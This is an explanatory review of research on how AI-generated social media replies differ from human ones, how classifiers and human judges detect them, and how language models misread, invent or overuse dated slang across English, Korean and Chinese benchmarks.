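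Grok's large number of users makes it harder to infer its error rate from news coverage. DW cites an estimate that Grok had 6.7 million daily users in 2025. If one in 10,000 of them received a wrong answer about a photograph on a given day, there would be 670 wrong answers, more than enough for journalists to report on. If it were one in 100, there would be 67,000, and the news coverage might look much the same. The Gaza cases also aren't independent of one another, since they involve similar photographs in the same few weeks.

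To measure how often automated replies go wrong, researchers would need to sample replies without knowing which were wrong. They would also need a way to identify the errors, which is difficult for tone because there is no answer key. They could instead compare machine replies with what real people wrote in the same setting.

### A Turing test without human judges

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI-generated replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. They asked nine open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, to answer posts as those users would. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a version of Llama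 3.1, had 70 billion.

In the standard set-up, each model received the post, a description by GPT-4o of the user's interests and style, and an instruction to reply in one sentence. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate machine replies from an equal number of human ones. They built it on BERT, a small language model often used to sort text, and tested it on messages it had not seen. If the machine replies had been indistinguishable from human ones, the classifier would have been right 50% of the time. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on each of the three sites.

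The researchers trained a second classifier on countable features of each reply to find out what distinguished the machine-written ones. They also used the program Empath to compare how often the replies touched on each of 194 topics and emotions.

| Site | Features that helped most, besides toxicity | Topics and emotions that differed |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hashtags, emoji, variety of words | Speaking, business, giving |
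| Bluesky | Number of words, word length, variety of words | Positive and negative emotions |
| Reddit | Variety of words, number of words, word length | Politics, aggression, power |

Toxicity, a score for how abusive a message is, was among the most useful features for distinguishing comments by nearly all models from those by people on every site. Positive emotion, affection and optimism also differed on more than one site. This is probably because people on social media insult each other and get carried away more than most models do, although a feature can be useful even if some models score higher than people and others score lower.

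The models were told to write one sentence, which may explain part of the result. People on Reddit can write a paragraph, so a reply's length could reveal its origin even if its tone were perfect. But length can't explain the differences in emoji or abuse, and better instructions did not remove those differences.

Pagan and colleagues tried several such improvements. The written description of the user had made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply, but showing the model ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. They also had each model write 20 candidates and used a separate classifier to pick the one that looked most human, which typically lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points. After this calibration, the BERT classifier was still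 right 70% to 80% of the time.

Among the remaining clues, hashtags and emoji mattered less, and average word length became the best clue on all three sites. Differences in emotion shrank, but positive emotion still differed on Bluesky and X, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit. On X and Reddit, toxicity became more important relative to the other clues. A model can evidently learn from ten examples how many emoji someone uses, but it is slower to learn how angry or affectionate that person gets.

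An accuracy of 70% to 80% is well above chance but too low for judging individual comments. As with rare errors in captions, most flags would be wrong if machine-written comments were uncommon. For example, if one reply in ten came from a machine, a classifier that was right 75% of the time about both human and machine replies would be wrong about three out of four replies it flagged as machine-written.

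### Why assistants sound less human than base models

Replies from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no instruction tuning, were the hardest to detect. Replies from the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were harder to detect than those from the instruction-tuned version, which has the same pretraining and size.

Pretraining text includes many arguments, jokes and half-finished sentences, and a base model that continues a thread tends to produce more of them. Instruction tuning and preference training then reward a narrower range of responses. If two possible replies to the café's farewell are "noooo" and "I'm so sorry to hear this. Thank you for all the lovely mornings!", a person choosing the better response from an assistant will probably pick the second. After many thousands of such choices, the model writes courteous, complete and mildly warm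 sentences for everyone, including people who would have written "noooo".

Pagan and colleagues similarly suggest that this later training introduces regularities of style. They did not test this directly, for example by checking the models at several points during the training, but their fine-tuning results fit it fairly well. Further training on real social media replies helped the instruction-tuned models most, presumably because it undid some of their politeness, but it made some base models easier to detect.

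A company that offers suggested comments still has good reasons to choose an instruction-tuned model, because a base model may ignore the request or continue the thread with an insult. A public library, for example, would not want its comments to have many of the traits that make a reply on X look human.

### Sounding right and saying the right thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured whether the machine replies meant the same as the real ones. They used a model that turns each reply into a vector, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the vector for the machine's reply and $\mathbf{b}$ the vector for the user's, their cosine similarity is

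$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two replies' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the replies are unrelated. The machine replies were only loosely similar to the real ones. Changes that made the machine replies harder to detect generally made them less similar in meaning to the real ones. Among the 20 candidates, the one closest in meaning was seldom the one that looked most human.

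The researchers see this as a conflict between two goals that current models can't reach together, but it may partly have a simpler explanation. A post has many suitable replies, and the comparison uses only the one the user happened to write. "Sorry to see you go, thanks for everything" is close in meaning to most things people would tell the café owner. "Who's going to feed the dog now" sounds more like a real customer, but it is close in meaning to the real reply only if that customer made the same joke. A bland reply is therefore more likely to match the real one in meaning and less likely to match it in style, even if the owner would be pleased with either.

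Choosing the candidate closest in meaning is also impossible in practice, because it requires the reply that the user has not written yet. A commercial tool can therefore copy only the user's style. YouTube bases its suggestions on the creator's own comments, which is the kind of help that worked in these experiments. The reply about the scoop shows the limits of that help, because it may well have sounded like Basinger but had nothing to do with what he would have said.

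Other measures have trouble with tone too. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) scores predicted replies in several ways, including cosine distance, the length of the reply compared with the real one, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Suppose a regular at the café really wrote "Gutted, best coffee in town":

| Predicted reply | Words shared with the real reply | Suits a farewell? |
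|---|---|---|
| "Congrats, best coffee in town" | 4 of 5 | No |
| "Heartbroken, you'll be sorely missed" | 0 of 5 | Yes |

Word overlap strongly favours the cheerful reply, even though that reply would hurt the owner. Cosine similarity should do better in principle, because it doesn't require the same words, but the phrase "best coffee in town" would still raise the wrong reply's similarity to the real one.

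### What human judges notice

People are much worse than classifiers at spotting machine-written text. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) showed judges one caption at a time and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. The captions came from 229 people and five captioning models. The researchers summarise the judges' success as

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{judged human} \mid \text{human}) + P(\text{judged machine} \mid \text{machine})\right]$$

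which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The judges recognised 67% of the human captions but only 46% of the machine ones, so $D$ was about 0.57. They did little better in the laboratory than online. Simple computer programs trained for the task outperformed them.

The models in this study are old, and one-sentence captions offer few clues. But Pagan and colleagues cite a similar result for social media, from 2025 work by Bouleimen and colleagues in which human judges mistook online discussions written by language models for ones written by people.

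Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the judges' situation matters as much as their ability. When people read finished conversations, they identified the machine speakers only 47% of the time. When judges questioned both a person and GPT-3.5 live and compared the answers, they identified the machine every time. Someone scrolling through comments is in the first situation. They see a line or two, can't easily ask a follow-up question, and have no human version to compare it with.

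It is harder to judge whether a text sounds like one particular person. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), participants rated how well tweets from three models matched their supposed authors. Gemini and Llama got the most favourable ratings, and GPT-4o did moderately well. Llama's tweets reused more of the authors' own words, while Gemini's paraphrased more and were rated about as highly. Participants were unsure in fewer than 15% of cases, but their confidence doesn't show that an author would have been happy to post the tweet.

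The classifiers can succeed where the judges fail because they train on thousands of examples, from which they can learn that machine replies use slightly longer words or express too little anger. A reader who sees one reply can't learn this, because a person could easily have written any single reply with long words. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), a collection of German and English replies, also starts from the expectation that single posts can be plausible while a large set shows consistent patterns. For example, "Love the cozy atmosphere" is an ordinary comment under one photograph, but it would look strange under every photograph in someone's feed.

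### Comparing whole collections of text

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures this kind of difference directly. It describes each text by a set of linguistic features that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988 to compare registers, such as how often a text uses contractions or first-person pronouns. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between a collection of human texts and a collection of machine texts. In its usual squared form, with $k$ as a measure of how similar two texts are, this is

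$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]}_{\text{human with human}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]}_{\text{machine with machine}} - 2\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]}_{\text{human with machine}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs of texts. The result is zero if the two collections have the same mix of features. Suppose that two human texts have an average similarity of 0.6, a human and a machine text also 0.6, and two machine texts 0.8. The result is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.2. In this example, a machine text resembles human texts as closely as they resemble each other, and the difference appears only because the machine texts are too much alike.

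The text from all seven open models in the study differed from human writing on the five datasets, and rewording the prompts did not change this. How close the models came to human writing depended on the register. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen models with 8 and 27 billion parameters did relatively well on nearly all the datasets. Pagan and colleagues had also found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like than smaller models. However, both studies tested open models, and commercial systems that suggest comments may behave differently because their developers train them differently.

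A low discrepancy also depends on choosing the right human texts for comparison. "OMG bestie" would stand out among replies from public libraries, though hardly among replies on X in general.

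## Why do models misread slang or use it after it has dated?

The library's suggested reply to the café uses "OMG bestie", which doesn't suit a library, and "on fleek", which is dated. A model that writes "on fleek" today may still be able to define it correctly. In other cases, a model has never learned a term or knows only an older meaning, like the model that reads "sick" as a complaint.

These faults need different tests. Asking a model to define "on fleek" shows whether it knows the phrase, but not whether it would use it in a library's reply or after it has dated. Most studies test understanding, so much more is known about the slang that models misread than about the slang they use after it has dated.

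### How a model falls behind

A model can learn slang correctly and still sound out of date. Suppose its training text covers five years, with the same number of words from each, and contains two terms for the same thing.

| Uses per million words | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old term | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| New term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.8 |

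If the model reproduces the average, it overuses the old term 2.8-fold and underuses the new one 4.4-fold (8 ÷ 1.8) compared with year 5. By that year, people use the new term eight times as often as the old one, but the model still uses the old one about 1.5 times as often as the new one.

Real training text is rarely spread so evenly. If year $t$ supplies a share $s_t$ of the text and people use a term at rate $f_t$ in that year, the model's rate is

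$$\hat{f} = \sum_t s_t f_t$$

Training data tends to include less text from the last months before the cutoff, for example. With shares of 25%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the model would use the old term 2.95 times per million words, hardly more than before. But its rate for the new term would drop to 0.95, underusing it by a factor of 8.4.

After the training cutoff, the model uses each term at the same rate while people's usage keeps changing. If people's use of the old term falls to 0.5 per million words in year 6 and their use of the new one rises to 12, the original model overuses the old term by a factor of 5.6 and underuses the new one by a factor of 6.7.

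This sketch gives a reason to expect a lag but can't be used to predict its size, because it leaves out many other influences on a model's word choice. A model predicts each word from its context, so a post full of this year's slang makes the new term more likely, while a formal letter makes slang of any age less likely. A user can also ask for plain language in the prompt. Preference training can encourage or discourage slang regardless of how common it was in the pretraining text, and a web search can add newer text to the input. Training text also includes remarks such as "nobody says that any more", from which a model could learn that a term has dated, though ordinary uses of the term probably far outnumber them.

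The lag is a form of distribution shift, because the comment that suits a photograph of a stylish café has changed since 2015.

### Words that models haven't learned

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mind the Gap* (Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, 2021) among the early papers showing that language models do worse on text written after their training data. *Mind the Gap* covered newer text in general, while *NEO-BENCH* (Jonathan Zheng, Alan Ritter and Wei Xu, 2024) focused on new English words. It tested models on translating sentences with new words, filling gaps, writing definitions and predicting text that contained the words.

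KoNeoBench applies some of the same tasks to 1,785 Korean words and phrases that first appeared in the news between about 2020 and 2024. Software proposed 1.6 million candidates, most of them fragments, misspellings or other errors. Lexicographers kept 1,269 and found another 516 themselves, partly by looking for wording such as "a neologism called".

In one task, nine models had to fill in a word missing from a real sentence by choosing from five options: the right word, one close alternative and three random neologisms. The models averaged 47% correct, compared with 20% for guessing, and GPT-5.4 did best with 66%. Most wrong answers were the close alternative, so the models usually recognised the subject of the sentence but not the exact word.

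The models did worse at working out which words a blend or abbreviation came from, and none reached an $F_1$ of 50%. One item combines "hell" with Kosdaq, a Korean stock market, but GPT-5.4 explained it as "health" plus "doctor". Like the wrong objects in captions, these common words would be plausible in many other cases.

The models also wrote dictionary definitions, which Gemini marked out of 10. The average was 5.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.5. Scores fell fairly consistently for more recent words, as the time-lag explanation would predict. The kind of word may also have mattered, since the collection includes many pandemic terms, which newspapers presumably repeated more than most new words.

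Lee and colleagues point out that most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared, so the training cutoff can't be the only cause. Release dates are an imperfect guide because training ends earlier, but GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and still missed many words that were years old. Rarity is another likely cause, since a word can be several years old and still hardly appear in the training data. The collection contains 74 uses of a word for wearing ski clothes as everyday fashion, and 310 of an abbreviation for "today's workout".

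Native speakers had trouble with some of these words too. The researchers gave 20 native speakers 50 words for each of several tasks. The ten who had studied linguistics beat GPT-5.4 at filling gaps and finding source words, but the other ten did not differ significantly from it. GPT-5.4 beat the whole group on a task about the specialist fields of technical terms. A low score on KoNeoBench therefore doesn't mean a model understands new words less well than an ordinary reader.

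KoNeoBench also leaves out much slang. Its words come from newspapers, and the lexicographers excluded old words with new meanings and expressions used only by particular groups.

### New meanings and inside jokes

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,759 Chinese internet expressions, including abbreviations, puns, catchphrases and old words with new meanings. For example, the phrase for "fish farming" now also means keeping several romantic prospects going at once. The researchers asked 18 models to define each expression without context, and another model marked the answers. Its marks agreed with those of human judges 95% of the time on a sample of 1,000.

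The table compares GPT-5.1 with Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, the best model in the study.

| Correct definitions | GPT-5.1 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations of English phrases, such as "ACG" for anime, comics and games | 74% | 79% |
| Abbreviations of Chinese phrases, such as "yyds" for "forever legendary" | 47% | 77% |
| Newly coined words | 49% | 66% |
| Old words with new meanings | 55% | 67% |
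| All expressions | 51% | 68% |

Kimi-K2.5 leads by 5 percentage points on English abbreviations but by 29 on Chinese ones. A likely reason is that it trained on more Chinese internet text, since more recent training data alone should have given it a more even lead. Knowledge of slang therefore depends on whose conversations the training data contain as well as on when the data end. Both models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so they may do better in ordinary use.

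Models seemed to do much better on new meanings when they saw the words in sentences. GPT-5.1 defined only 55% of the words correctly, but when asked which of four sentences used a word's new meaning, it was right 96% of the time. This test is easier than it looks, because the other three sentences all used the word's standard meaning. A model without knowledge of the new meaning of "fish farming" can still pick out the one sentence that has nothing to do with fish.

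A model can define a pun correctly and still fail to recover the phrase behind it. Zhao and colleagues tested models on puns that replace Chinese characters with similar-sounding ones, giving them an example sentence and asking for the original phrase. Kimi-K2.5 failed on 28% of the puns it had defined correctly. For example, it recognised one as a playful spelling of "lose one's wits" but then answered with a word for dementia. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so some answers marked wrong had nearly the right meaning. But in a comment, replacing a joke about being silly with a medical term could offend someone.

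### The same phrase as praise and mockery

A model can also identify a phrase's usual meaning but misinterpret how someone is using it. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied this problem in content moderation, where people or software look for harmful posts. They collected 100 expressions popular with Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. Manisha Mehta, a member of that generation, was about to start ninth grade when she presented the paper, according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*.

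"Let him cook" usually means that someone is doing well and others shouldn't interfere. In one exchange in the study, a player says it admiringly about a streamer who is about to win a tournament. In another, a player says it to mock someone who thinks he can win a one-on-one match. Likewise, "you ate that up" is praise under a drawing but an insult under a selfie, where "I guess" and a skull emoji are added. A filter that treated these phrases the same way every time would either remove compliments or let mockery through.

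The researchers tested four models, 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The table shows their scores for explaining the expressions, recognising how context changes them, and identifying possible harm.

| Group or model | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
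| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

Every model scored more than 20 percentage points lower on identifying an expression's possible harm than on explaining the expression, and the moderators scored 34 points lower. Three of the four models beat the moderators on context, which suggests that software could sometimes help moderators, although neither group did well at spotting harm.

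The young people's lead is probably exaggerated. The researchers scored the models against interpretations that young people had validated, and the young people saw screenshots from the platforms while the models got only the phrase. The models also answered general questions, such as how a phrase might vary between gaming and social media, whereas a moderator usually judges a particular message with replies and emoji around it. That context might help a model considerably, so the scores don't show how often it would misjudge a real conversation. Developers have since replaced all four models.

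Moderation software can also mistake harmless slang for abuse. Mehta and Giunchiglia report a 23% higher rate of false alarms for expressions common among young people from minority communities. They cite earlier research alongside this figure, so it is unclear how much of it comes from their own test.

The 404 Media article lists "ate that up", "secure the bag" and "sigma" as phrases the models failed to recognize, and treats this as a sign of outdated training data. Outdated data may explain the failure with "sigma", whose meaning has kept changing, but it is a poor explanation for "secure the bag", which was already popular in the late 2010s, well before these models finished training.

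### The slang that models make up

Tests of understanding don't show which words a model chooses when it writes. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, had GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3 produce about 58,000 slang entries, each with a term, a definition and an example sentence. In some runs the model supplied a term for a meaning taken from the Online Slang Dictionary, and in others it also chose the meaning. The researchers compared the results with 9,115 of the dictionary's entries.

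The dictionary has a fairly even mix of invented words and ordinary words with a slang meaning, but both models strongly favoured invented words. GPT-4o's invented words were also more elaborate, averaging 2.4 to 2.6 meaningful parts, compared with 2.0 for those in the dictionary and 1.7 for Llama's.

The subjects differed even more. Sex, money, other people and swearing were prominent in the dictionary's definitions, while GPT-4o's were full of words such as "energy", "excitement", "playful" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest, but didn't test, that preference training steers models away from offensive subjects. That explanation would fit the excessive warmth of many machine-written replies. Companies will usually want their comment software to avoid sexual slang, but the cheerful slang it uses instead may not sound like anything people say.

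Some of the difference may come from the study's design. The prompts asked for novel slang, which encourages invention, and people who contribute to slang dictionaries may prefer rude or memorable terms. The study also covered only two models, both from 2024.

GPT-4o writes a different kind of slang from the established kind, but its odd choices don't seem to come from ignorance of real slang. When it had to choose among four options, it picked the right dictionary term for a sentence 96% of the time and the right definition 99% of the time. Some of this recognition may be memory, since the dictionary is online and could have been in its training data.

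### Measuring whether slang has dated

None of these studies measures how often models use a term after people have stopped using it. Wu and Sun come closest because they examine what models write, but a slang dictionary is a poor standard for current usage because it keeps terms long after they go out of fashion. A model that imitated it perfectly could use slang that is decades old. KoNeoBench dates its words by their first appearance in the news, which shows when a word was new but not when people stopped using it. The claim that models use dated slang therefore rests on examples and the time-lag argument.

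Counting dated terms directly would take a lot of text. If people use a term once per million words, a sample of 100 million words should contain about 100 uses. At ten words per comment, that sample would be 10 million human comments, and the comparison would need as many machine-written ones. A model that used the term 2.8 times as often as people do would produce about 280 uses.

With an open model, researchers could read the probabilities directly instead of writing all those comments. They could take real comments that used either the old term or the new one, remove the term, and calculate how likely the model was to choose each. Repeating this for comments from different years would show which year's usage the model matched most closely. Outsiders often can't do this with a commercial model because its provider may not reveal the probabilities.

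People would still need to judge the results, because dated slang isn't always a mistake. Old school friends might use "on fleek" as a joke, and a term that embarrasses a 14-year-old may sound normal to people in their thirties.

### Newer training data

Newer models generally did better in KoNeoBench, but this doesn't show that retraining alone helps, because many of them are also larger or differ in other ways. Results are more mixed among models from the same developer. Sizes are in billions of parameters where the developer has published them.

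| Earlier and later model | Release dates | Gaps filled correctly | Definition score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | April 2025, March 2026 | 55% → 66% | 7.2 → 7.5 |
| Solar-10.7B, Solar Pro3 | December 2023, January 2026 | 38% → 44% | 3.5 → 6.7 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (7.8), EXAONE-4.0 (32) | December 2024, July 2025 | 47% → 53% | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7), Qwen3.5 (9) | September 2024, March 2026 | 40% → 47% | 5.6 → 5.6 |

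The two Qwen models are the most useful pair to compare because they are similar in size and came out 18 months apart. The newer one is better at choosing a word that fits a sentence but no better at defining words without help. EXAONE-4.0 shows the same pattern, although it is four times the size of its predecessor. More recent training data don't seem to guarantee that a model learns rare new words. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training data, since developers change much else between releases. Training the same model twice, with and without the latest text, would isolate that effect.

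In the invented example, retraining would also do more to teach new slang than to remove the old. In year 6, people used the old term 0.5 times per million words and the new one 12 times. A model retrained on equal amounts of text from all six years would use the new term 3.5 times per million words, reducing its underuse from 6.7-fold to 3.4-fold. Its rate for the old term would fall only from 2.8 to 2.4, reducing its overuse from 5.6-fold to 4.8-fold, because the old text would still be in the training data. Training on year 6 alone would give the right rates but would discard five sixths of the data.

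New text may also contain slang that models wrote, and a model trained on it can pick up their habits. After Wu and Sun trained Llama on slang invented by GPT-4o, the words Llama invented became more elaborate, rising from 1.7 to about 2.0 parts per word. Training on slang from the dictionary raised the figure only to 1.8. If many comments on the web come from models that overuse an old term, the next generation of models may learn it as current slang.

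### Examples and search

Putting a usage example in the prompt is quicker than retraining. In KoNeoBench, adding one example sentence from the news raised the average definition score from 5.9 to 7.2, and GPT-5.4's from 7.5 to 8.7. Scores also dropped less for recent words. When the models had to assign each word to one of 16 categories, such as health or education, their average accuracy rose from 37% to 51%.

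Zhao and colleagues also tried example sentences on the 1,058 Chinese expressions, 22% of the total, that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. Each model got between 37% and 50% of these right with one sentence, and between 53% and 67% with three. A language model that had been given the definitions wrote the sentences, so they may reveal more than an ordinary post would. The Korean test used sentences based on real news, so its results are better evidence of how much examples can help in practice.

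Zhao and colleagues conclude from the gains that the models mostly already had the knowledge and needed context to use it. The models may instead have inferred the meaning from the sentences, as a person does with an unfamiliar word. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a post explained, but tests with made-up expressions would help to show which explanation is right, because a model could define those only by inference.

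A more important problem is that a usage example explains a term without showing whether people still use it. A sentence from 2015 would help a model define "on fleek" but might also make it more likely to use the phrase. Recent comments by the person about to reply would be a better guide, because they show how that person writes now. YouTube's reply tool already uses such comments, and they helped in experiments by Pagan and colleagues, who did not check whether the slang became more current.

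Search could supply both meanings and dates. Lee and colleagues recommend retrieving usage examples automatically, but they didn't test this. In their experiments they supplied the example sentence themselves, whereas a real system would have to detect that it needed an example and find a good one.

Models may struggle to recognise when their knowledge is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to dated slang: facts that change, such as who coaches a football team or leads a government. Asked who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. In six open models, common methods for detecting uncertain or incorrect answers performed close to chance at identifying facts that had changed since training (an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57). A classifier that the researchers trained on the models' internal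 vectors to find outdated facts reached 0.83 to 0.95.

If slang behaves similarly, a system that searches only when the model is uncertain will rarely look up "on fleek", because the phrase was common in the training data. The comparison is loose because a coach leaves on a particular day, while slang fades gradually and at different times in different groups. Elbadry and colleagues did not study word choice, so their classifier might not detect dated slang.

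A search can also return old material. In the invented example, 8 of the old term's 14 uses per million words come from year 3, so a search that ignored dates would find mostly pages from when the term was most popular. Those pages would explain the term correctly but make it look current. Counts by year would show the decline, but a search tool that returns only the best-matching pages doesn't provide them.

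A public library can avoid the problem more easily by telling its software not to use slang. "Thank you for everything, we'll miss you" would have suited the café's farewell in 2015 and still would. But this instruction doesn't help the software understand slang in the café's posts, and it would make the comments suggested to a teenager sound too formal.
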